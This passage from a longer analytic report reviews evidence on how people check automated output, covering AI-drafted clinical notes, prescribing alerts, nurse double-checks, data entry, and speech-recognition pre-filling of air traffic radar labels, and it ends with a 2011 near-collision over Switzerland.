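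Most studies that compare AI drafts with human notes use unedited drafts. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that human notes scored higher in all five test consultations. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain in a noisy room, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. A scribe vendor's study, cited by Fox and colleagues, found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. At those rates, physicians who removed the invented content from just over a third of the affected drafts would match the rate in their own notes, provided they introduced no errors. This comparison does not account for omissions.

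There is little evidence on whether physicians catch a third of the errors in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that few researchers have compared real drafts with the notes clinicians finally signed. According to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians edited most drafts before signing, particularly the assessment and plan. But an edited note can still contain an important error.

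Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians to rate 356 AI-drafted notes from their own visits. Over 80% of the drafts were free of significant errors, but a small number could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians were good judges because they knew what had happened during the visits, but they could report only the errors they noticed, so the study cannot show how many they missed.

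The best figures on missed errors come from replies to patients' messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. According to a summary by epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics adds that all but one physician sent at least one faulty reply. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

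In this experiment, qualified people working in their own field caught few of the errors in the drafts. The errors were harder for them to see than they would be for a controller, because they were reading an answer they had not yet worked out for themselves. The experiment does not show that the drafts made replies worse, because no group wrote replies without them.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the physicians in this experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, contrary to what Skitka's work and the Vienna label suggest. The experiment had four planted errors, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that people don't always miss omissions more often than factual errors.

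In real use, clinicians can also ignore a bad draft. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found 0.69 errors per draft, but only 0.27 in the drafts that clinicians chose to use. Choosing which drafts to use is therefore a fairly effective check. The used drafts had relatively more errors of clinical reasoning, such as failing to tell the patient to seek urgent care, because a missing warning in a fluent draft does not put readers off the way clumsy writing does.

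How people make corrections also matters. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly or telling the AI what to change. Telling the AI what to change took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced new errors. A controller who corrects a label by picking the value from a menu is editing directly, so spoiled entries should be rare, as they apparently were in Vienna.

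### Prescribing with right and wrong alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) most clearly separates the benefits of automation from its harms. The researchers asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients, using a list of medicines for each. Every list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient, which the students were supposed to leave out.

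For three of the patients, the students had no computer support. For three others, an alert appeared when they entered the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, the software gave no alert about the dangerous medicine but gave one about a safe medicine. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they had instructions to always check against a drug reference available on the screen.

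| | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe comparison medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| All prescribing errors | 320 | 132 | 597 |

The first two rows give shares of the scenarios. The last row includes other mistakes, mostly in copying.

Without software support, students missed about half of the dangerous medicines. When the software gave no alert, they missed more than three quarters, apparently because they took the lack of an alert as a sign that the prescription was safe. They also left out a good medicine in nearly two thirds of the cases where a false alert warned against it. Telling them to double-check did not prevent this, as Skitka's experiments would suggest. Interruptions and longer medicine lists made no clear difference.

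The results also give a break-even point, which Lyell and colleagues did not calculate. If the software is wrong on a share *x* of patients, total errors match unaided work when

132(1 − *x*) + 597*x* = 320

so *x* is about 40%. Counting only the two kinds of error that the experiment provoked, it is about 30%. The support therefore reduces errors overall as long as it is right for more than 60% to 70% of patients. Wickens and Dixon found a similar threshold of about 70% across many other tasks.

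That figure makes the software look better than it should in two ways. It assumes that people respond to a wrong alert in the same way however rare such alerts are, but rarer failures probably surprise them more. It also treats a missing medicine as no worse than a dangerous one. The experiment also included a dangerous medicine in every list. If most lists were safe, correct alerts would have fewer chances to help, and false ones would do relatively more harm.

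Even so, the arithmetic shows how people can be strongly biased in individual decisions and still get better results overall. Evidence from hospitals is consistent with this. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites one review in which electronic ordering with decision support reduced prescribing errors in hospitals, and another that found fewer errors and less harm from drugs in emergency departments. These systems presumably mislead their users at times too, but they are right often enough to reduce errors overall.

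*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites an experiment in which radiologists misclassified mammograms after a supposed AI program suggested the wrong answer. It also cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a machine's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. These findings show that wrong suggestions can mislead clinicians. They don't show whether a screening programme finds more cancers with the software, because that also depends on how often the suggestions are right and how many cancers radiologists miss without them. A trial that gives radiologists only wrong suggestions can't measure the software's benefit, and reporting only the total number of cancers found would hide the errors the software causes.

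### A second nurse

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before one of them gives it to the patient. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) repeats a theoretical calculation from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in Canada, in which an independent second check reduces a 5% error rate to 1 in 400 (5% times 5%). This assumes that the second nurse misses only one error in twenty and that the two nurses' mistakes are unrelated.

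Measured effects are far smaller than the 95% reduction predicted by theory. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which researchers found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines after a single check and 2.12 after a double check. They doubted that this 29% reduction mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking. The two figures are probably similar by coincidence, since they measure different things.

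Other comparisons are too small to help. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that went from having two nurses check several kinds of medicine to having one. Staff reported four errors in the seven months after the change and five in the same months of the year before. Incident reports include only errors that somebody noticed and chose to write down, so counts this small could miss a large difference in either direction.

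The intensive care paper also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies it covered had not established whether the second check was independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* distinguishes an independent check from a "primed" one. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's result. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" and the second agrees. Both produce the same two signatures. Interruptions, heavy workload, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the check is unnecessary all push nurses towards the quicker, primed check.

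The 29% might understate what the second nurse catches. A nurse who knows that a colleague will check may take less care, which the oncology paper calls diffusion of responsibility. The second nurse then has more errors to catch, and part of that work only makes up for the first nurse's reduced care. Pre-filling is less exposed to this problem, because the software's accuracy does not depend on whether someone will check its output.

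By this distinction, checking a radar label is only partly an independent check. The controller decides on the value before the software produces one, which is the hard part of an independent check and takes no extra time here. But nothing makes the controller compare the two values.

### Entering the data twice

Clerical data entry is the clearest test of checking methods, because the right answers are on paper and researchers can count every mistake. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to enter 30 data sheets once, enter them once and then check them by eye, or enter them twice.

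The students who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who entered the data twice, and did not do significantly better than students who had not checked at all. Because of these errors, 66% of the students who checked by eye got the wrong value for a standard measure of a questionnaire's reliability, sometimes off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

People may be bad at finding their own mistakes, so checking someone else's entries is a closer match to checking a machine's. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011), 38 students each checked 680 entries that someone else had made and that contained planted errors. Those who typed the data again, with the computer highlighting any mismatch, left an average of 0.47 errors. Those who compared the screen with the paper by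 eye left 12.42, or 1.8% of the entries. The students worked in a quiet room with no other task, so distraction is unlikely to explain the errors they missed. The poster doesn't give the number of planted errors, so the catch rate can't be calculated.

In a third method, the administrator read the paper aloud while the student looked at the screen. This left 1.14 errors, almost as few as typing everything again, but only seven students used it and the difference from checking by eye was not statistically significant. The method is still interesting for air traffic control because controllers already have to listen for mistakes when pilots repeat a clearance over the radio. A controller who looks at the label during this readback hears the value while seeing what the software entered, much like the students who used this method.

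Typing an entry twice works better than reading it over because the person no longer has to notice errors. Whoever retypes the entry only has to be right most of the time, since the computer finds every difference between the two versions. An error survives only if both versions contain the same one, or if somebody resolves the difference in favour of the wrong version. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* explains that a third person often settles the differences in clinical research.

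Suppose each of two typists gets 1% of entries wrong, independently, and that two wrong entries in the same field agree one time in ten. Then both make the same error in

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001

of the fields, or one in 100,000. If one typist enters the data and another reads it over with a catch rate of 50%, one field in 200 stays wrong. The calculation breaks down if both typists misread the same smudged digit, or if both skip the same field, since two blanks match perfectly.

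With pre-filling, the controller and the software each have a version of the clearance, as in double entry, but the controller's version exists only in their memory, so the computer can't compare the two. Real double entry would require controllers to type every value as well as say it. With the Vienna failure rates of 7.5% for the software and 7.0% for manual entry, the two versions would disagree on at least 13% of commands if the failures were independent. The controller would have to settle about one mismatch a minute, in addition to doing all the clicking that pre-filling was supposed to save.

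In data entry, having people check only the uncertain answers also works well and takes less effort. *Quality of Data Entry* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared single typing, double typing and a scanner on 398 questionnaires from hip replacement patients. When the scanner's reading of an answer was uncertain, the software stopped until a person had decided. In 21,608 tick-box fields, single typing left eight errors, double typing one and the scanner one. A person had to decide 0.25% to 2.2% of these answers.

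Handwritten numbers were harder for the software, which referred 20% of them to a person. In 297 fields, single typing produced two errors, double typing one and the scanner three, which is too few to rank the methods. Paulsen and colleagues also counted a field as correct whenever all three methods agreed, so they would have missed any error common to all three. The tick-box result is still good evidence that people don't need to check every entry, provided the software flags the ones likely to be wrong. A speech recogniser that assigns high confidence to mistakes such as "three" for "two" can't do this reliably.

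### What predicts a gain or a loss

The studies differ in too many ways for any single feature to explain the results. The error rate of unaided work matters most when compared with the machine's. The medical students missed half of the dangerous medicines on their own, so even fallible alerts could help a lot. The emergency physicians made few errors with the keyboard and many more with the speech system. The typists in Paulsen's study got only one tick-box field in 2,700 wrong, but the scanner made even fewer errors. Manual entry in the Vienna trial was error-prone by clerical standards, which favours pre-filling.

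Whether the check is independent has the largest measured effect, with about a 30-fold difference between typing the data again and reading it over. A lack of independence also explains why a second nurse's check helps much less than would be expected from the arithmetic.

Checkers need time, but time alone does not ensure that they catch errors. Transcriptionists, whose job is to edit notes, removed 94% of errors, while the physicians who signed the same notes corrected much less. Johnson's students had all the time they needed and still missed errors when they checked by eye.

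The value of knowing the right answer beforehand is harder to establish. The table puts together the shares of errors that different checkers removed.

| Who checked | What they knew beforehand | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriptionists (Zhou and colleagues) | nothing, but they had the recording | 94% |
| Physicians signing their own dictation (Zhou and colleagues) | what they had said, typically a day earlier | 29%, or 49% of the clinically significant errors |
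| Physicians reviewing drafted replies (epocrates) | their general medical knowledge | 25% to 35% |
| Students whose software gave no alert (Lyell and colleagues) | some pharmacology, with a reference to hand | 22% |
| Controllers in Vienna | what they had said seconds earlier | about half |

People who already had the answer in mind tended to be better at finding errors than those who had to work it out, at least for the errors that mattered. This is only a rough pattern, because some errors were harder to find than others. The transcriptionists did best, even though they knew nothing in advance. They had a recording they could replay, and their job was to compare the text with it. An approach controller has no recording to replay and, in heavy traffic, no time to do so. Pre-filling does save some time, which controllers can use to check labels or watch the aircraft.

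## Whether the time saved improves attention to traffic

In the Vienna trial, pre-filling removed almost 15 minutes of mouse work from each hour. Helmke and colleagues allow for time spent checking, which leaves at least five of those minutes. That is a lot of time in a busy approach sector, but whether it makes the work safer depends on how controllers use it.

Supporters of pre-filling expect controllers to spend the time saved watching aircraft. They could scan the whole screen more often and notice sooner that two aircraft are converging or that a pilot has misunderstood a clearance. But entering a clearance may help controllers remember it, so those who stop entering clearances might know less about the traffic even though they have more time to look at it. Both effects could occur and partly cancel out.

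### Spare capacity in the colour-naming task

Controllers seldom choose the highest workload rating, even in extremely busy traffic. Ahrenhold and colleagues, in the volume by Helmke and Ohneiser, therefore added a second task to supplement the controllers' own ratings. The task was based on the Stroop test, a classic test in psychology.

Ten minutes into each run, the task became available for ten minutes on a touch screen to the controller's right. When the controller pressed a start button, the name of one colour appeared in another colour, such as "RED" in green letters. The controller had to select the colour of the letters and could then start the next item. Traffic took priority over the task, so a controller with more spare capacity should get more items right.

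In medium traffic (30 arrivals an hour), the average number of correct answers rose from 34.3 with the mouse to 47.8 with pre-filling. In heavy traffic (42 arrivals an hour), it rose from 19.9 to 34.2. After correction for practice, the probability of so large an improvement arising by chance was 3.6% in medium traffic, 2.3% in heavy traffic and 0.3% for both together.

This is good evidence that pre-filling leaves controllers with more capacity for something else, but weaker evidence that they had less to think about. The mouse and the touch screen both need a hand and the controller's eyes, so removing the mouse work would help with colour naming even if controllers had to think just as much about the traffic. A second task with spoken questions and answers would not have needed a hand, but it would have competed with the radio.

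The colour-naming task also gave controllers another use for the time they saved. If each answer took three seconds, which is only a guess, the 14 extra answers took 42 seconds. In an average ten minutes, pre-filling freed about 50 seconds if checking took as long as Helmke and colleagues allow for, and almost two and a half minutes if checking took no time. Colour naming may therefore have used up most of the net saving, leaving controllers little extra time to attend to the aircraft.

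Ahrenhold and colleagues sensibly regard the spare capacity as a reserve for incidents rather than a reason to give controllers extra work. But they also conclude that it increased the controllers' situation awareness, their grasp of what the aircraft are doing and will do next. The support for this claim comes from a questionnaire. The colour-naming results cannot support it, because a controller can have time to spare and still look at the wrong aircraft.

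### What the controllers reported

Every five minutes during a run, controllers heard a tone and rated their workload from 1 (underused) to 5 (excessively busy). After each run they filled in several questionnaires. The table shows the average change with pre-filling, corrected for practice. The figure in brackets is the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least that large in the same direction. Negative changes are in pre-filling's favour.

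| Measure | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload during the run (1 to 5) | −0.09 (10.6%) | −0.39 (0.5%) | −0.25 (0.3%) |
| Task load, six questions (1 to 10) | −0.37 (9.2%) | −0.44 (13.0%) | −0.41 (4.4%) |
| Average and peak workload (1 to 10) | −0.47 (4.2%) | −0.25 (22.7%) | −0.36 (4.6%) |
| Situation awareness, six statements (1 to 7) | −0.17 (8.6%) | −0.33 (5.3%) | −0.26 (1.8%) |
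| Mental workload, fifteen questions (1 to 7) | +0.19 (27.3%) | −0.38 (2.5%) | −0.10 (30.2%) |

Most of the changes favour pre-filling, but they are small, typically less than half a point. The probabilities are also one-sided, counting only changes in the observed direction. The more common two-sided test would double them, leaving only the first and fourth rows below 5% for both traffic levels together. The rating during the run is the most convincing of these results and, like the colour-naming task, indicates that controllers had more spare mental capacity with pre-filling.

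On the individual task-load questions, physical demand fell by 0.81 points (0.4%) and effort by 0.84 (0.2%) with pre-filling. Mental demand fell by only 0.42 (8.5%), and time pressure and frustration did not clearly change. This pattern is what one would expect if pre-filling mainly saved clicking and did less to reduce thinking.

The situation-awareness questionnaire asked how often certain things had happened during the run. The largest improvement, 0.49 points (0.5%), was for the statement "there was a risk of forgetting something important", which gave entering spoken values into the labels as its example. Controllers whose software enters the values will worry less about forgetting to enter them, so this improvement does not show that they knew more about the aircraft.

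Controllers also agreed more with two statements more closely related to attention to traffic: that they were ahead of the traffic (0.32 points, 1.4%) and that they could plan their work as they wanted (0.31 points, 4.3%). But there was almost no change in how often an unexpected event surprised them or how often they started to focus on a single problem or aircraft. If pre-filling had greatly improved their awareness of traffic, they would probably have been surprised less often. However, the runs contained no emergencies, so there may have been few surprises to avoid.

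### The results that point the other way

The questionnaire on mental workload asked how much effort particular parts of the job had taken. In heavy traffic, controllers found several of them easier with pre-filling, including identifying potential conflicts (by 0.67 points, 1.8%) and scanning the radar or other displays (0.75 points, 3.3%). In medium traffic the questionnaire showed no overall gain, and some parts of the job seemed to become harder:

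| Effort needed to | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate the future traffic situation | +0.60 (5.3%) | 0.00 |
| Recognise a mismatch between the data and the traffic picture | +0.63 (7.8%) | +0.21 (28.0%) |
| Prioritise requests | +0.54 (5.9%) | −0.42 (4.1%) |
| Recall necessary information | −0.03 (47.1%) | −0.25 (21.6%) |

With fifteen questions, a few unfavourable results are not surprising. If pre-filling made no difference and the answers were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one question looking as bad as the first row does in medium traffic. A common correction for testing fifteen questions would require a probability below 0.33%, and none of the results meets that standard, including the favourable ones for heavy traffic. The favourable results are more numerous, though, with six of the fifteen questions improving at the 5% level in heavy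 traffic, where chance alone would produce about one. The same controllers answered all the questions, so these six results are not independent.

The question about mismatches deserves more attention than its probability suggests, because it is the only one of the fifteen on which pre-filling did worse at both traffic levels, and there is a good reason to expect that result. Controllers who enter values by hand can usually assume that a value in the label is one they entered, but pre-filled values may be wrong and need to be compared with the clearance. Checking may therefore use up some of the effort that pre-filling saves. The increase in the effort of anticipating traffic has no such obvious explanation, and it disappeared in heavy traffic, where losing track of the aircraft would matter most.

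Recalling information did not become harder at either traffic level. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that controllers will forget what they no longer enter, because people do not always notice what they have forgotten.

### Flight strips and memory

In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States planned to replace paper flight strips with electronic displays, and researchers debated how the change would affect controllers' memory of the traffic. V. D. Hopkin, of the Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine, argued that handling strips helped controllers remember it. A controller might push a strip out of line as a reminder, and would more easily recall why after moving it themselves. Psychologists had also found that people remember what they produce or do themselves better than what they only see.

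Vortac, Edwards and colleagues (1994), in *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control*, tested this with 20 instructors from the Federal Aviation Administration's academy, all qualified en-route controllers. Ten used paper strips normally and made an average of 127 marks on them in a half-hour scenario. The other ten were not allowed to write on or move their strips, which showed only four of the usual 31 items of information and were in holders the researchers had glued together.

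Sixteen minutes into one scenario, the researchers stopped the traffic and asked the controllers to turn away from the radar. They had to mark each aircraft's position and callsign on a blank map and then fill in missing details on strips that showed only the callsign.

| Measure | Normal strips | Strips they could not touch |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft placed on the map with the right callsign | 30% | 44% |
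| Aircraft placed on the map, with or without the callsign | 63% | 75% |
| Altitudes recalled for aircraft on the screen | 23% | 25% |
| Average time to answer a telephone call | 23.1 seconds | 27.7 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but the differences in memory were at least not in the direction Hopkin feared.

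Not writing seemed to help on the measures where the groups differed. Pilots made three requests before they had entered the controller's sector, so the controller had to ask them to wait and then remember to come back to them. The controllers who could not write on their strips remembered to grant more of these requests. They had also planned 80% of the turns they later ordered, compared with 52% for the controllers who could write.

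The result for turns may be less favourable than it looks. In the other scenario, the controllers who could not write had about one more route change left to make at the end. They may have planned better, or they may have been slower to notice that an aircraft needed a turn. Either would make their actions match their plans more closely, and Vortac and colleagues mention both possibilities. They suggest that controllers could take a more strategic view because they did not have to keep records, but a lower workload should also have helped them answer the telephone faster, and it did not.

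*How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips* (Albright, Truitt and colleagues, 1996) reports a second experiment, which measured how long controllers watched the radar display. Twenty working controllers from Atlanta handled simulated traffic in their own airspace, once with strips and once with only a notepad, while an observer timed their viewing with a stopwatch. Without strips, they watched the display for 19.0 of the 25 minutes, compared with 14.2 minutes with strips. Their performance and self-rated workload did not differ significantly.

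This is the clearest evidence that controllers use time saved on records to look at traffic. It also shows that they can misjudge their own attention, since several said they could watch the radar *less* without strips. The Vienna controllers may have been just as wrong about their attention, by either overestimating or underestimating it.

Controllers also took longer to grant a pilot's request without strips, an average of 35 seconds compared with 24. They had to call up flight plans on the computer far more often (22 times in a run, up from six), and Albright and colleagues think this explains the delay. Pre-filling should not cause that problem because it leaves the information on the screen. When controllers did write on the notepad, they mostly noted headings and speeds they had assigned. A radar label also holds these values, so a complete label is probably a useful memory aid whoever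 fills it in.

Pre-filling should threaten memory less than the loss of strip marking did, because controllers still choose each clearance and say it aloud. They only stop repeating the value with the mouse. Because that is the only step removed, Vienna controllers probably also gained less time for watching traffic than the Atlanta controllers did. The Atlanta strips stood to the right of the radar, so controllers had to look away to write on them. The Vienna labels were on the radar screen, so controllers were at least still looking at that screen when they opened a menu.

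Later trials with electronic strips concentrated on workload. In one trial in Helmke and Ohneiser's volume, ten controllers from Lithuania and Austria managed several simulated airports from one remote tower while speech recognition filled in their strips. Results from a secondary task again indicated a lower workload. As in Vienna, the task measured spare capacity and did not test what controllers remembered about the traffic.

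### How to measure attention to traffic

*Multimodal Human Machine Interaction Technologies at Controller Working Positions* (Ohneiser, 2026) covers 16 series of simulations with more than 200 participants and lists better situation awareness among the potential benefits. The simulations tested several technologies, including speech, gestures and eye tracking. For pre-filling radar labels in Vienna, the evidence of better awareness is the twelve controllers' self-reports.

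A more direct test would be to stop the simulator at moments controllers could not predict and blank the screen. Controllers would then state the cleared altitude and heading of a few aircraft and name the two that were about to come closest together. Their answers on altitude and heading would show whether entering values by hand helps them remember those values. Their answers on the closest pair would show whether they use the saved time to understand the traffic better. Each controller would be tested with both the mouse and pre-filling, without a colour-naming task to take up the time saved.

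Stopping the traffic is artificial, so a second version could leave the simulation and the screen running. A colleague would telephone the controller with a question, and the researchers would time the answer. They could also have a simulated aircraft fly through its cleared altitude and measure how long the controller took to notice. This test would come closest to measuring what matters for safety, though each run could include only a few such events because controllers would begin to expect them.

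Eye tracking could add detail by measuring how long controllers went without looking at each aircraft, especially aircraft that had not just received a clearance. If pre-filling improves attention to traffic, the longest gaps should become shorter. Total time spent looking at the radar screen would be of little use in the Vienna set-up, because the labels are on the same screen.

But controllers can look at an aircraft without noticing a problem. Li and Li, in *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, used eye tracking and machine learning in a simulated control task to tell whether someone who missed a visual warning had not looked at it, had looked without seeing it, or had seen it and misunderstood it. Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the unseen and unaware*, also used eye tracking to sort missed warnings into types, based on a standard model of situation awareness. Both studies are about warnings,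 so their methods would need adapting to pre-filled labels, but they show why researchers should question controllers about the traffic as well as track their gaze.

### More traffic for each controller

The 2015 Düsseldorf trial provides some indirect evidence that the time saved benefits traffic. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2019), in *Cost Reductions Enabled by Machine Learning in ATM*, report that flights were shorter when speech recognition supported the controllers, saving 50 to 65 litres of fuel per flight. They attribute this to controllers spending less time on entries and more on guiding aircraft. Part of the saving could also have come from the arrival manager, which had more complete information when fewer clearances were missing. Shorter flights show that controllers guided aircraft efficiently, but not that they noticed conflicts earlier.

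Helmke and colleagues present the freed capacity as a way to address rising traffic and cost pressure as well as safety. Ohneiser points to a shortage of controllers. A manager could therefore be tempted to give each controller more aircraft, and the Vienna figures allow a rough estimate of the effect.

Controllers scored 34.2 on the colour-naming task with pre-filling at 42 arrivals an hour, and 34.3 with the mouse at 30 arrivals an hour. By this measure, raising traffic by 40% after introducing pre-filling would use up the entire gain in spare capacity.

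The controllers' workload ratings suggest that much less extra traffic would cancel the gain. With pre-filling, the average rating rose from 2.39 at 30 arrivals an hour to 2.87 at 42. If the rise was linear, it would reach 2.48, the rating for mouse entry at 30 arrivals, at about 32 arrivals. Estimates of the extra traffic that would cancel the gain therefore range from two to twelve arrivals an hour across the two measures. That range is too wide for setting traffic limits, and the small workload difference in medium traffic could be due to chance.

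More aircraft also create work that pre-filling does not reduce. Twenty aircraft form 190 pairs and 28 form 378, so 40% more aircraft means about twice as many pairs that could conflict. Most pairs are too far apart to matter, but the controller has more of them to rule out. Pre-filling also does not free up the radio frequency, which was already crowded in heavy traffic.

Labels could remain more accurate with pre-filling even if traffic increased. With 40% more clearances and the same error rate, the 14 errors an hour that remained with pre-filling would become about 20, still well below the 32 with the mouse. This assumes that busier controllers would still catch the same share of the software's failures, which is optimistic because people monitor less well when other tasks compete for their attention.

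The greater danger is that the speech recognition fails after the centre has raised its traffic limits. Controllers would immediately have to go back to using the mouse, with more aircraft than they used to handle that way. In the Vienna trial, workload ratings were highest and colour-naming scores lowest when controllers used the mouse at 42 arrivals an hour. A centre that wants to use some of the saved capacity for extra traffic should therefore limit traffic to what controllers can manage without pre-filling, unless it can reduce traffic quickly when the system fails.

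## Which wrong entries can lead to harm

Pilots follow the spoken clearance, so a wrong entry in the radar label does not by itself change an aircraft's path. In live traffic, the entry can cause harm only if a person or a program later relies on it.

The controller who spoke the clearance relies on the label less than anyone else, at least for the first minute or two. A planning colleague, a controller starting a shift or the controller of the next sector may not have heard the clearance and may have only the label to rely on. The Vienna trial hardly tested how these other controllers use the label, because each controller worked alone.

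### Which alerts use the cleared level

The most important program is short-term conflict alert, a safety net that warns controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close. Guidelines from EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for air navigation safety, give a warning time of up to two minutes. In its simplest form, the alert projects each aircraft's path using only radar positions and the altitude the aircraft transmits, so a wrong entry in the label does not affect it.

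A centre can also set the net to use the cleared flight level from the label, so that it predicts a descending aircraft will stop at that level. The online article *Cleared Flight Level (CFL)* gives the example of an aircraft descending towards another in level flight. If the cleared level is 1,000 feet above the lower aircraft, the net gives no alert as long as the pilot complies. This avoids false alerts in an everyday situation.

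According to the second part of EUROCONTROL's guidelines, a safety net that uses cleared levels warns early if there is conflicting traffic at the level an aircraft is heading for. If an aircraft flies through its cleared level, this net warns only once the aircraft has passed it, whereas a net that doesn't use cleared levels warns earlier of every such case that would cause a conflict. A missing or wrong entry affects only the net that uses cleared levels, and the effect depends on where the aircraft are.

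EUROCONTROL advises centres to consider cleared levels in conflict alert only if controllers already have to enter them systematically for other purposes. Pre-filling makes that condition easier to meet, so it could encourage a centre to connect its conflict alert to the labels. The labels would contain fewer wrong entries, but each one could do more harm because the alert would use it.

Two other programs use the cleared level. An adherence monitor compares it with the aircraft's actual level and warns if the two differ. Medium-term conflict detection, a planning aid, can show a conflict as real or only potential depending on the level in the label. EUROCONTROL has separate guidelines for the safety nets that warn of high ground, restricted airspace and deviations from the approach path, so its comparison does not cover them.

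### A missing level, a wrong level and a wrong aircraft

In this invented example, aircraft A is descending at 2,000 feet a minute towards its cleared level of 160. Aircraft B is flying level at 150 on a crossing path. If A stops at 160, the two are safely apart.

Now the controller forgets about B and clears A to 140. The software outputs nothing, so the label still shows 160, but the pilot descends to 140. A conflict alert that uses cleared levels stays silent until A passes 160. By then, A is 1,000 feet above B and 30 seconds from reaching B's level. If the label had shown 140, the alert could have come much earlier.

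In this case, the controller's mistake causes the conflict and the missing entry delays the warning. A missing entry can also cause a conflict by itself. If B were not there, the clearance to 140 would be safe, but a colleague who sees 160 in A's label may clear another aircraft to climb to 150, into A's path.

If the controller says 140 and the software enters 160, the alert is just as late as with a missing entry, and the label is more convincing because it appears to contain the new clearance. If the controller instead says 160 and the label shows 140, the net projects A down through B's level and gives a false alert, which the controller then has to investigate. EUROCONTROL considers the net effective only if such nuisance alerts stay below an acceptable number.

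| Level spoken | Level in the label | Alert that uses cleared levels | Alert that uses radar data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 160 | rightly silent | may give a false alert |
| 140 | 140 | warns early | warns as A approaches B |
| 140 | 160 | silent until about 30 seconds before A reaches B's level | warns as A approaches B |
| 160 | 140 | false alert | may give a false alert |

The dangerous entries are those that make an aircraft appear to stop short of other traffic, so the direction of an error matters more than its size.

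When the software enters a correct command for the wrong aircraft, two labels end up wrong. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues give a callsign error rate of 0.6% for the Vienna recordings, or one callsign in 165. With about 8,850 transmissions in 28 hours of traffic, that is about two errors an hour before anyone checks the entries. If the controller clears DLH446 to 140 and the software enters the value for DLH457, the label of DLH446 keeps its old level, as with any missing entry. The label of DLH457 shows 140 instead of the level the controller gave that aircraft.

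If DLH457 is flying level at 180, an adherence monitor can detect that it is not descending, although the monitor has to allow pilots time to start. But if DLH457 is descending from 200 to 160, its movements fit the wrong entry until it levels off at 160 two minutes later. Meanwhile, a colleague may expect it to continue to 140 and leave 160 free.

### When the alert and the controller use the same number

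EUROCONTROL describes conflict alert as adding "independent alerting logic" to the controller's own monitoring. If conflict alert uses cleared levels, its logic is still independent, but it relies on the same data as the controller and so is not an independent safeguard. In the third row of the table, a controller who glances at A's label sees 160 and has no reason to suspect a conflict. Conflict alert also calculates from 160, so it can miss the same conflict.

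An adherence monitor checks the entry better because it compares the label with an independent measurement. But it can react only when the aircraft's movements contradict the entry, which in this example also happens when A passes 160.

EUROCONTROL's guidance on using controller entries in conflict alerts is about levels, so the altitude cell matters most for these alerts. Altitude errors halved with pre-filling in Vienna, although wrongly added altitude entries became slightly more common. A centre whose conflict alert system uses cleared levels would probably be better off with pre-filling than with manual entry. The larger accuracy gains for speeds and headings would do little for this system and would mainly help people and sequencing tools.

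### A near-collision over Switzerland

In one incident, several people overlooked a mismatch between the flight level a controller spoke and the level in the system. On 10 June 2011, a Germanwings Airbus was descending towards Stuttgart. The Geneva and Zurich control centres had agreed that Geneva would hand over such flights at flight level 280. According to the Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165*, the Geneva controller entered 280 but told the crew to descend to 250.

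The crew set 250 and, on first contact with Zurich, reported descending to that level. The controller in Geneva was working with a trainee and the trainee's coach, and two controllers were handling the flight in Zurich. None of the five noticed the discrepancy. The coach and trainee were busy with another traffic problem, and an air force exercise had added to the workload.

Meanwhile, a Hahn Air business jet was climbing towards the Airbus on an almost opposite course. It was cleared to flight level 270, which would have been safe if the Airbus had stopped at 280. Conflict alerts sounded in Zurich about 35 seconds before the dangerous convergence and in Geneva about 28 seconds before it. By then the collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which work independently of the ground, were also reacting. The business jet's crew received an instruction to climb from their system, but broke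 off the climb when a controller told them to descend. At the closest point, the aircraft were 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically, while the rules required 5 miles or 1,000 feet.

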